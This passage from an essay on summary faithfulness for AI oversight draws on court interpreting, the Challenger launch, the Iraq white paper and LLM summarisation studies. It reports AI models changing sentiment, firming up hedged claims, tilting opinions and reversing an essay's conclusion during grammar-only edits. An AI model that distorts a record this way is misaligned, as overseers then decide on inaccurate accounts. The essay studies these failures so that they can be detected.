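| Yi | 250 tag questions, 50 Mandarin interpreters in a simulated remote trial | Interpreters left out 55 tags (22%) |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 52% also overstates how often force was lost, because some of the changes were good interpreting. Hale argues that when an English lawyer uses a falling tag to express suspicion, as in "So you wrote a report, did you", a Spanish tag would turn the remark into a genuine question. Several interpreters kept the suspicion by dropping the tag and opening with "Así que" ("So").

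In the 17 hearings Hale analysed for her 2004 book, interpreters also turned statements into questions, which she argues made cross-examination less coercive. Reviewing the book in *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, Angermeyer (2005) accepts that it documents such changes in detail but criticises its statistics. Hale ran no significance tests, yet once called a difference of four percentage points significant. Angermeyer also doubts her claim that the results extend to any pair of languages, because tags are a difficulty specific to certain languages.

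Interpreters almost systematically left out "well", "now" and "you see" at the start of questions. Hale thinks this was mostly because they concentrated on the content and didn't realise that the form was deliberate. In one American hearing, a lawyer repeated a question on purpose. The interpreter said he had already translated it, and the lawyer replied, "Try again." A summary writer would be at least as likely to remove the repetition.

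Yi's 50 Mandarin interpreters all worked from the same recording, which gives a more detailed picture. At one point the prosecutor said the defendant was unsure of his evidence because he was not being truthful. One interpreter turned this accusation into a question about whether he was telling the truth, and another into an order to tell the truth. Both versions keep the topic of honesty but omit the prosecutor's claim that the defendant is lying. The interpreters also softened "I put it to you", the formula with which a lawyer challenges a witness's account.

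The same people had said in a survey that the manner of a question matters and that they should reproduce it. A summary writer's assurance that the summary preserves the question is similarly weak evidence that it does.

In *Specialised Experts in Court*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored how well 50 Mandarin-English interpreters preserved features such as hedges, fillers and politeness. Those who worked consecutively, speaking after each speaker had paused, did better than those who interpreted simultaneously. The researchers suggest that simultaneous work leaves less attention for anything beyond the main content. One interpreter said they left out fillers because "we focused on getting the main message right".

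More experienced interpreters did better, with correlations of about 0.4. Certification level made no measurable difference, but 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same certificate, so the study was unlikely to detect one. Both studies used 50 interpreters and a simulated drug trial over Zoom, and they may well share recordings, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies.

Besides changing the force of testimony, an interpreter can change who is at fault or how a witness knows something. Hale (2001), in *Excuse me, the interpreter wants to speak*, describes a witness who said he did not understand the lawyer's questions. The interpreter rendered this as "your questions are very confusing", which shifted the fault to the lawyer, who protested. In another hearing, a witness said her husband had told her that a man was there, "so I turned around to see". The interpreter said that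 she turned around "and saw him", which turned second-hand evidence into an eyewitness account.

A good faithfulness checker should catch the second change, because turning to look is not the same as seeing. It might well miss a substitution described in Hale's review, in which Scottish sign-language interpreters replaced "incident" with "trouble". Trouble is a kind of incident, but the word already suggests that something went wrong.

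Keeping a speaker's exact words does not guarantee that a reader will understand what the speaker meant. When a lawyer suggested to an Aboriginal witness in Australia that an old man "didn't go in the boat, did he?", the witness answered "Yes". He was agreeing that the man had not gone. An English speaker could easily take the answer to mean that the man had gone.

### What the changes do to jurors

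In juror experiments, people usually hear the same testimony in different styles and then rate the witness. William O'Barr and colleagues found that witnesses who hesitated, hedged, used fillers and were excessively polite seemed less credible, competent and intelligent than those who gave the same content without these features. Interpreters can add or remove all of these features. In one of Berk-Seligson's recordings, a defendant said in Spanish "It's a small house", and the interpreter added "Well" to the start of the answer.

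Berk-Seligson tested hedges and politeness separately. Mock jurors rated a witness more negatively when the interpreter kept the hedges in the Spanish testimony than when the interpreter dropped them. Polite forms raised the witness's ratings for convincingness, competence, intelligence and trustworthiness. The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures* describes related results from Gibbons and Grabau (1996). Witnesses did better when the interpreter used more formal English, but generally seemed less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter put their words in the passive voice. Changing "the agent deleted the file" to "the file was deleted" in a summary also hides who deleted it, which is a separate reason to avoid the change.

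Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000), in *Well…ah…*, measured verdicts rather than ratings of the witness. Hispanic mock jurors heard a prosecution witness, in some versions through a Spanish interpreter. In the interpreted versions, 47% of jurors convicted the defendant when the testimony had no hedges or hesitations, and 34% did when it had them. That 13-point gap is large for a few words like "well" and "ah". The gap also varied with the jurors' dominant language, so its size may not carry over to other groups.

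Language also made a difference in Berk-Seligson's experiment. Jurors who understood Spanish rated the hedged and unhedged versions about the same. Hale suggests they may have listened to the witness and ignored the interpreter. If so, direct access to the source protected them. But Berk-Seligson's own explanation is that Spanish speakers find hedging more acceptable, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

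Hale's own experiment bears on whether interpreters can achieve equivalent effect. Spanish speakers rated recordings of four witnesses in the original Spanish, while English speakers rated three English versions of the testimony: the one the court had heard, a polished one without hesitations or hedges, and one that copied the witness's style as closely as possible. The polished version got the best ratings. The close copy got almost the same ratings as the Spanish original, so at least on these scales, with these witnesses, it had nearly the same effect as its source. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of raters differed in more than language. Angermeyer describes them as Spanish-English bilinguals and English-speaking law students.

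Angermeyer also questions whether interpreters should copy a witness's style at all. Listeners may find people who speak hesitantly or in a non-standard dialect less credible, but this reflects the listeners' prejudices and is little evidence of the witness's honesty. An interpreter who copies the style invites the same prejudice. Equivalence of effect therefore needs a limit, because the original can have effects that a fair decision should not depend on.

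A summarizer needs to distinguish hedges that express doubt from hedges that are only habit. If a reviewer of the coding agent wrote "I think long tasks are probably safe, but I only looked at five", a summary that says "the reviewer considers long tasks safe" omits information the overseer needs. If the reviewer starts every sentence with "I think", the overseer loses little when the summary drops the phrase. Telling the two apart requires reading more than one sentence by the reviewer.

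### Where the comparison with summaries fails

A translator tries to keep everything in a text, whereas a summary writer has to drop most of it. House classes abstracts as versions rather than translations, because they have a special purpose the original did not have.

This makes the interpreters' error rates hard to apply to summaries. A researcher can compare each of 1,957 questions with its Spanish rendering and count the missing tags. But a four-sentence summary of 400 test runs omits nearly everything, so a count of omissions would be just as high for the question-first summary as for the 97% summary. The same difficulty limits back-translation, in which a second translator turns a text back into the original language for comparison. Catford's shifts are also hard to apply, because a shift is a departure from an expected counterpart, and most sentences in a long record have no counterpart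 in the summary.

Summary writers can also reframe evidence by choosing which results to report, because a summary is expected to leave some out. Interpreters rarely have this option, since a court would object if they rendered only the favourable answers.

In court, speakers are present and can correct mistakes about what they meant. When an Australian magistrate misheard "South America" as "South Australia", the witness corrected the mistake as soon as the interpreter passed on the question. An overseer who reads "under 1% of all runs" has nobody present from the 40 long test runs to correct a misunderstanding.

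Summaries have two advantages over court interpreting. An interpreter who changes a question can change the witness's answer, and the original exchange then never takes place. A summary leaves its source record intact, so an overseer who has doubts can go back to it. A summary is also often in the same language as its source. Spanish interpreters sometimes have no good equivalent for an English tag, but someone summarising the coding agent's tests can copy the overseers' question word for word in one sentence.

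## Writing down what the summary has to keep

An overseer can name the respects in which a summary has to match its record, much as House does for translations, and list them in a short written specification. The overseer should write it before the summary exists, because someone who has already read "97% of runs kept to the rules" will probably list a success rate and may never think of the number of long tasks.

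The person who has to decide should write the list, or at least sign it. The coding agent's developers know the tests better, but they probably also want the agent to get write access.

### Eight items

The table fills in the list for the coding agent. It assumes the overseers have a third option, which is to grant access for short tasks only.

| Item | What counts as a change | Entry for the coding agent |
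|---|---|---|
| Question | The same evidence could lead to a different answer | "Has it been shown that this coding agent can safely be given write access to production systems?" |
| Burden of proof | Inconclusive evidence leads to a different outcome | Whoever wants access has to show that it is safe. If the tests leave this open, the answer is no. |
| Options | An option disappears, a new one appears, or one becomes the default | Grant access, refuse it, or grant it for short tasks only |
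| Reference point for numbers | The reader gets only successes or only failures, or a rate out of a different total | Give the runs that kept to the rules and the runs that broke one, with totals for short and long tasks |
| Scope | A finding covers more or fewer cases than it does in the record | The results come from 360 short and 40 long test runs, not from work on live systems |
| Certainty | A hedge or a range goes missing, or becomes stronger or weaker | The rate of violations that get through on long tasks could be anywhere from under 2% to about 20% |
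| Who holds which view | A view loses its holder, moves to someone else or turns into a plain fact | Three of the four reviewers would grant access. This is their judgement, not a test result. |
| Dissent | A disagreement vanishes, or loses its reason or the dissenter's expertise | One reviewer would refuse. Give the reason, and any special knowledge this reviewer has of long tasks. |

Changes outside these rows don't count.

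An overseer can fill in the question, the burden of proof and the options before the tests run, because they are part of the decision. The other five entries seem to require knowledge of the record, which the overseer has no time to read. The overseer can instead write them as instructions. An overseer who suspects that length matters can write "Report violations separately for short and long tasks" without knowing the results. If nobody suspects this, a more general instruction may still work, such as "Name any group of runs in which violations cluster."

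The 97% summary fails on nearly every row. The question-first summary does much better but still doesn't pass. It omits the option of granting access for short tasks only, gives no reason for the dissent, and leaves the reader to infer what should happen if the evidence is thin. Adding two or three sentences would fix this.

### Burden of proof: the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would slow the O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F at launch. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke up soon afterwards, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident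 later took testimony from the people who had argued that evening about whether to launch.

Thiokol and NASA had argued by telephone. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center rejected Thiokol's reasoning, and one of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled. When someone asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he had to say he couldn't. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting, but a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching.

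Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show they had enough data to launch, but this time they had to show that launching was unsafe. Lund agreed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and they couldn't. He said he hadn't realised until several days later that the roles had switched.

The engineers had no flight data below 53°F. That was a reason to wait under the usual rule, but under the rule they found themselves following that evening, it meant they had no case for waiting. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on that flight.

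The participants disagreed, and their testimony may be unreliable because they were explaining themselves after a disaster. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, denied that anyone had told Thiokol to reconsider. Hardy had also said that he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management gave way, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer, so management might have set aside a written rule too. But a rule such as "If the data do not cover the forecast temperature, do not launch" would at least have made the switch hard to miss.

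Later that night, at about 5 a.m., Marshall's director, William Lucas, asked how the matter had ended and received a summary. By his account, he heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather, but that everyone had discussed it thoroughly and agreed there was no problem. He also saw a signed fax with Thiokol's recommendation to launch. When asked whether knowing that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight would have changed his view, Lucas said he was certain it would. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections at all. If summaries had needed an entry for dissent, whoever briefed these officials would have had to say who still objected.

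### Certainty and dissent: the Iraq white paper

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later the Director of Central Intelligence published a white paper on the same subject. Officials had adapted its main findings from the classified ones, so investigators were able to compare the two line by line for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

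| Item | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" biological agents | The same statement without "We judge that" |
| Certainty | The agencies have little specific information on chemical stocks, which are probably between 100 and 500 metric tons | Stocks are probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Who holds which view | The Department of Energy thinks that Iraq's aluminium tubes are probably not for its nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think that the tubes are probably for conventional weapons |
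| Dissent | Air Force intelligence thinks that a new drone is mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think that the drone is probably for biological weapons |
| Scope | Iraq would attempt biological attacks on the US if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver biological agents, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The official in charge of the white paper told investigators that he had asked for "we" to be removed for purely stylistic reasons. He didn't know whose name would go on the paper, so "we" might have referred to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was a judgement. These are a careful editor's reasons, but the edit still made assessments read as facts. A 1998 white paper on the same subject had used "we" only once and had kept the doubt with phrases such as "the evidence strongly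 suggests". If the certainty entry had read "Keep every expression of doubt, in whatever grammar", he could have removed "we" without changing the meaning.

Officials left out the agencies' names because they feared that publicising a disagreement between agencies would give Iraq a believable cover story. That reason is hard to reconcile with the white paper itself, which said publicly that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It didn't tell readers that these specialists included the government's nuclear experts. The committee found that in the disputes over both the tubes and the drone, the dissenting agency was widely regarded as the leading authority.

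A majority can hide an even split among the agencies that analyse intelligence from all sources. In the classified estimate, "most agencies" thought the tubes were for nuclear work, but that majority included two agencies that collect intelligence and do not do this kind of analysis. The four that do were split two to two.

Some hedges had disappeared before anyone started on the white paper. The classified estimate's key judgments stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and two CIA analysts told investigators that "we judge" or "we assess" would have been more accurate. A State Department analyst was troubled that the key judgments did not better reflect the rest of the estimate, because many readers read only that section. Most analysts also said that more time would not have changed their fundamental judgments, which turned out to be badly wrong. A specification can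 require a summary to preserve the doubts in its record, but it can't correct errors like these in the record itself.

### What to do with the source's own framing

If the source is slanted, a summariser can keep its framing, replace it with neutral wording, or show several framings together. Most of the relevant research is about news.

In *P3SUM*, an early attempt to keep the framing, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) first used a classifier to label news articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. With the language models and summarisation systems of the time, the label changed between article and summary in more than half of cases. It also changed for 57% to 61% of the reference summaries that researchers use as a gold standard. Some of these changes may be noise, since a short text gives a classifier less information.

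Their own system starts from random noise and refines the whole summary step by step. At each step, the classifier compares the draft's political stance with the article's, and the system adjusts the draft to reduce any difference. This kept the label in 54% to 55% of cases on three sets of articles, against 49% to 54% for the best competing system on each set, but it still changed the label almost half the time. Telling a language model to preserve the stance was no more reliable, and helped in only five of nine comparisons.

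Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, had more success with moral framing, meaning language that presents something as right or wrong. In one of their examples, an article quotes environmental groups condemning an American climate plan. Summarizing this as "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but loses the strength of the condemnation.

They reasoned that journalists choose morally loaded words deliberately, so a summary should keep as many of them as it can. They compared five prompts, each with a limit of 200 words:

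- The plain prompt asked only for a summary.
- The direct prompt added that the summary should preserve the author's moral framing.
- The two-step prompt told the model to list the morally loaded words first and then keep as many as possible.
- The annotated prompt supplied a list of such words that people had marked in the article.
- The classifier prompt supplied a list from a smaller model that the researchers had trained on such markings.

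They tested these on 60 articles with three open models and chose the summaries from Llama-3-70B for human evaluation. Sixty-two crowd workers highlighted passages they considered morally framed and rated how well each one survived, from 1 to 5. Eight media researchers rated whole summaries of 24 articles on the same scale.

| Prompt | Loaded words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Share of expert remarks about added moral framing |
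|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 3% |
| Direct | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14% |
| Two-step | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23% |
| Annotated | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 17% |
| Classifier | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2% |

The classifier prompt got the best ratings from both groups, with little or no drop in automated measures of summary quality. The crowd rated it only about a quarter of a point above the plain prompt. The experts saw a larger improvement, but they rated 24 articles, too few to reliably distinguish the four prompts that asked for moral framing. Simply asking for moral framing accounted for more than half of the improvement the experts saw.

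The direct and two-step prompts also had a side effect: the experts often noticed moral language in the summary where the article had been neutral. An overseer who tells a model to "preserve the reviewers' concerns" might likewise get a summary containing concerns that no reviewer had. The classifier prompt largely avoided this, perhaps because it gave the model a list of words that were in the article.

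Counting the loaded words a summary keeps is not a good way to check it. The annotated prompt kept the most loaded words but didn't get the best ratings, and the number kept did not correlate significantly with the crowd's scores. Quotation marks can also mislead. The experts tended to like quotations, and the classifier summaries contained about three times as many quoted passages as the plain ones. But one two-step summary put "regrettable" and "negative" in separate quotation marks, although both came from a single longer quotation.

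### What neutral wording removes

*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) compares neutral summaries with frame-preserving ones. The task was to say whether a news article casts a person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. GPT-4o was right 93% of the time when given the full article, 95% when given a summary written to preserve the framing, and 69% when given a neutral summary.

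The neutral prompt had explicitly asked for the person's "involvement, actions, and framing" in a factual and neutral tone, but the model seems to have put the neutral tone ahead of the framing. The other prompt told the model to mirror the article's bias and reflect it strongly, which may have made the slant plainer than it was in the article. That would help a classifier but could mislead a person, and nobody tested human readers.

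Whether the loss matters depends on the article and on what the reader wants from it. One article in the dataset, about Bill Gates, mentions the billions he spends on climate work but dwells on his carbon footprint and brings in his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein. A reader who wants to know what Gates said in the interview may be better off without this framing, but someone studying the outlet needs it.

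### Choosing between the three

The argument for keeping the source's framing is that a model that removes slant has to judge what counts as slant, and it may mistake a justified warning for overheated language. But keeping the framing also passes the source's bias on to the reader. If the coding agent's developers had written up the tests and opened with "97% of runs kept to the rules", a summary that kept their framing would look much like the 97% summary. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem and could reinforce stereotypes in the original article.

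Neutral wording protects the overseer from the developers' enthusiasm, but it can also remove a warning. Suppose the dissenting reviewer wrote, "It would be reckless to give this agent write access." A neutral summariser might write, "One reviewer did not support write access." This records the reviewer's vote but makes a charge of recklessness look like a mild preference, and an overseer would reasonably treat the two differently. A writer can present a success rate neutrally by reporting the failures too, but there is no equivalent method for a word like "reckless".

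Showing several framings avoids having to pick one. Liscio and colleagues suggest pairing a summary that keeps the framing with a neutralised one, and the experiments in which people saw opposing frames give some reason to expect a benefit. But an overseer who reads 250 words a minute and handles thirty requests a day would need 24 minutes to read one 200-word summary of each request and 48 minutes to read two, plus time to compare them. Somebody also has to choose which framings to show, and giving two of them equal space can make a fringe objection look like half of the argument.

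Much of this conflict disappears if the overseer separates the source's stance from the question to be decided. The stance is evidence, so the summariser should report it and say whose it is. A summariser who writes "Write access would be reckless" instead of "One reviewer called write access reckless" passes on the same warning but also endorses it. The overseer sets the question, which may not appear in the source. For example, developers often write about how well their agent performs, and a summariser who takes the question from their report changes what is being decided without telling anyone.

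For most approvals, a mixed standard seems best. The summariser takes the question, the burden of proof and the options from the specification, states numbers neutrally, and reports opinions without softening them, naming who holds each one. Several framings are worth the reading time when the record contains a real dispute about how to interpret the evidence. One reviewer might compare the 7.5% rate on long tasks with zero, while another compares it with the rate at which human engineers make similar mistakes. The overseer should see both comparisons, because choosing between them is part of the decision.

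### When the question is badly put

Overseers can write bad questions. "Why is the agent ready for production?" assumes that it is ready, and "Is the agent safe?" doesn't mention write access or the length of the tasks. A summariser that answers a better question without saying so may help the overseer, but the overseer can't distinguish this from the substitutions that the specification is meant to prevent.

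The summariser should print the question as the overseer wrote it, answer it as far as the record allows, and add a labelled note that explains the problem and suggests new wording. If the question assumes something that the record doesn't support, the note should come first. For "Why is the agent ready for production?", the note could read: "The tests do not establish that the agent is ready. Three violations got through in 40 long tasks. Suggested question: has anyone shown that the agent can safely have write access, and for which tasks?"

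The overseer then accepts or rejects the new question, and the specification records both wordings and the name of the person who chose between them. The summariser should not make this choice, because a model that could approve its own questions could steer the decision as easily as one that changed them silently. The summariser should add such a note only when the better question could lead to a different decision, because an overseer who gets one with every request will stop reading them.

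## What AI models change when they condense or rewrite

A specification like the one for the coding agent is worth writing only if summaries would otherwise drift from it. Researchers have measured several kinds of drift in AI-written text, including changes in sentiment, emphasis, certainty and opinion. They mostly studied product reviews, interviews, essays and social media posts, so applying their results to oversight is again reasoning by analogy.

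### Sentiment in reviews and interviews

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. Their framing score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

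φ = (1/n) × Σ [1 if the source label ≠ the summary label, otherwise 0]

If a model summarises ten reviews and three labels change, φ is 0.3, or 30%. Across all the models and both kinds of text, φ averaged 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives 21.86% because it covers only four of the models. Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3 and Gemma 3 during peer review, and these two models raised the average.

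| Model | Reviews: sentiment changed | Interviews: sentiment changed | Reviews: opening overweighted | Interviews: opening overweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

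Alessa and colleagues also report the direction of each change for the four older models. Most label changes were to or from neutral, and few were between negative and positive. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.9% of review summaries were more favourable than the review and 8.1% were less favourable. Phi-3-mini more often made reviews less favourable, mostly by turning positive reviews neutral. In interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1%) and from neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%). An overseer therefore can't correct for the changes by assuming that every summary is slightly too favourable.

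Some of the measured drift may be classifier error. The classifier, GPT-4o-mini, matched customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 Amazon reviews. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, both labels would be right in 0.92² ≈ 85% of cases, and about 15% of summaries would seem to have changed even if none had. That is roughly the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models on reviews. The real noise is probably lower, because a review that is hard to classify is likely to have a summary that is hard to classify too. Rates above 40% are harder to explain this way, but they are for interviews, and the 92% figure is only for reviews.

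One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that the rates also lack a human baseline. Alessa and colleagues agreed, but replied that people could never write summaries on the scale that models do, so the important question is whether the models' rate is acceptable. But a baseline would help an organisation choose between a model and a person for its most important cases. Human summaries may have the same problem. In the news data that Liu and colleagues used, the political label changed for more than half of the reference summaries.

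### Too much weight on the opening

To measure emphasis, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts and compared each part with the summary. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A summary overweights the opening if its similarity to the first third (s₁) exceeds its similarity to the middle third (s₂) by more than 0.05:

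ψ = (1/n) × Σ [1 if s₁ > s₂ + 0.05, otherwise 0]

The published average of 10.12% depends on a threshold of 0.05, which is a rule of thumb, and a different threshold would give a different rate. The typical difference is small. For GPT-3.5-turbo on reviews, average similarity was 0.848 for the opening, 0.826 for the middle and 0.825 for the end. The difference is also consistent, and it was statistically significant on both datasets for all five models that Alessa and colleagues tested for it.

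Favouring the opening isn't always a fault. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, and their paper's academic editor replied that, if so, "there would be no point in summarization". A summariser also has good reason to favour the first sentence of a product review if the customer gives the verdict there and then describes the packaging.

An overseer risks getting a summary shaped by the order in which the record's writer chose to present things. If the coding agent's developers open their report with the success rate and put the dissenting review in an appendix, a model that gives more weight to the start of a document will tend to emphasize the success rate over the review too, even if nobody has asked it to make the agent look good.

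### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether changed sentiment affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a summary that calls a headlamp bright, versatile and perfect for camping, but omits the reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and a fiddly charging port. That summary could pass a faithfulness check, since the praise may well have been in the review too.

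People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, although it appears in the published abstract as "32% more likely". Readers of the summaries would also pay 4.5% more.

The researchers chose extreme examples, in which a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary. The four older models did this to only about 4% of reviews, so the 32 points do not measure the effect of a typical summary. The summaries were presumably also shorter than the reviews, and people may find it easier to say yes to a product after reading less. A third group that read equally short summaries with the complaints kept in would separate the two explanations.

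### Why sentiment is a weak stand-in for frame

Sentiment works reasonably well for product reviews, because reviewer and reader both care whether the product is worth buying, and a positive review nearly always means that it is. It works less well for interviews. A conversation about a famine will sound negative whether the guest wants more food aid or less, so a summary could reverse the guest's position and keep the same sentiment label. A summary could also replace a few grim details with a dry figure, which could change the label without changing what the guest was arguing for.

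A classifier might well call both summaries of the coding agent positive, and the framing score would then treat them as equally good.

### Broader and firmer claims

Other work measures properties closer to the entries in a specification, such as scope. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the scientific texts behind them. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the source did, even when prompted for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people.

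A model can broaden a claim just by changing the tense. "The agent kept to the rules in 360 short test runs" describes a test, but "The agent keeps to the rules on short tasks" covers every short task the agent will ever do, including untested tasks on live systems.

Language models also tend to make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them, according to *From ‘May’ to ‘Is’* (Belem, 2026). Changing the prompt reduced the distortion but did not remove it. The official who took "we judge" out of the Iraq white paper made the same kind of change, but he could explain his reasons to investigators.

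### Rewriting, where nothing has to go

A rewrite, unlike a summary, can keep everything. If models still change the content when they rewrite, lack of space cannot be the only reason for the changes.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) covers 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 versions of language models. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals, as measured by embeddings, but lost some numbers and capitalised terms (a rough proxy for names). How many they lost depended on the version. A high similarity score therefore gives an overseer little assurance that a rewrite has kept a particular number, such as the 40 long tasks.

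*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and AI models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars that the students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar correction only. The models changed the essays more than the students did, and mostly in one direction, while the students' small changes went in many directions. The researchers say the models often changed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar.

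One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. These changes turned an essay about whether the cars were worth having into one mostly about when to introduce them.

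These results call for caution for two reasons. The expert comments often asked for changes to claims and evidence, so a model given those comments and told to fix only grammar had conflicting instructions. And the main measure, distance between embeddings, depends on wording as well as meaning. Still, word counts suggest that the models rewrote heavily. Even when asked for minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

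The same group asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. People who had the model write much of the essay were 69% more likely to end up neutral than people without access. But they chose to rely on the model that heavily, and people with no strong opinion may be the most likely to do so.

### Which way the opinions move

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of the changes more systematically in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models to improve social media posts for and against topics such as abortion, feminism and atheism. The system prompt told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers together scored each original and rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias of a rewrite is its score minus the original's.

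Averaging this change in score over equal numbers of posts from each side distinguishes a tilt toward one side from added emphasis. Suppose a model moves a supportive post from 0.7 to 0.8 and an opposing post from 0.3 to 0.2. Both posts are now more forceful, but the average bias is zero. If the opposing post moves to 0.4 instead, the average is +0.1, because the model has shifted both posts toward support.

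Gemma 3 12B pushed posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it pushed them towards "against". The other models did much the same, apart from a few combinations of model and topic that showed no clear bias. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that models tended to favour, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

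The main analysis includes only rewrites that kept the writer's position, on the reasonable assumption that few people would post the opposite of what they think. Including the other rewrites gave similar results. The scores come from classifiers that are about 87% accurate on these posts, and no people judged the rewrites. One of the three user prompts also asked for a more engaging post, which encourages stronger wording but not favouring one side.

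A small tilt can grow when people respond to each other's edited posts. In the mathematical model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, each person repeatedly mixes their own starting opinion, with weight λ, and the AI-edited opinions of the people they follow, with weight 1 − λ. Each edit pulls an opinion towards a point that the AI treats as neutral, leaving a fraction m of the original distance. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the group's average opinion finally shifts by the average bias of a single round of edits multiplied by

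(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, this is 0.7 / 0.37 ≈ 1.9, so the tilt nearly doubles. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60% of users edited their posts with AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round. A panel of five overseers who exchange AI-polished comments could drift in the same way, although, unlike Twitter users, they have the record in front of them and can check the comments against it.

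### What readers notice

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers instead of classifiers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version of each paragraph from a numerical rating, bullet points or the full original, and the participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

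On scales from 0 to 100, writers with AI help seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but less angry. The distortion was smaller when the model had more of the source. It averaged about 5 or 6 points across 20 scales when the model had the writer's full paragraph, compared with more than 10 when it had only a rating or bullet points.

The effect on confidence was very uneven. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded among the least confident gained about 18 points, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. If the coding agent's reviewers polished their comments with AI, an overseer would find it harder to tell the reviewer who was sure from the one who was guessing after looking at five long tasks.

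The writers were a weak safeguard because they changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. In a later experiment, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance. This changed how extreme the writers seemed by about one point, which could be chance.

### From rewrites to summaries

These rewriting studies give strong reason to doubt that a summary will keep its source's stance just because the model was instructed to preserve it. They also show that a model can change a text's position even when it has enough space to keep it. They do not provide a rate that applies to summaries of test records.

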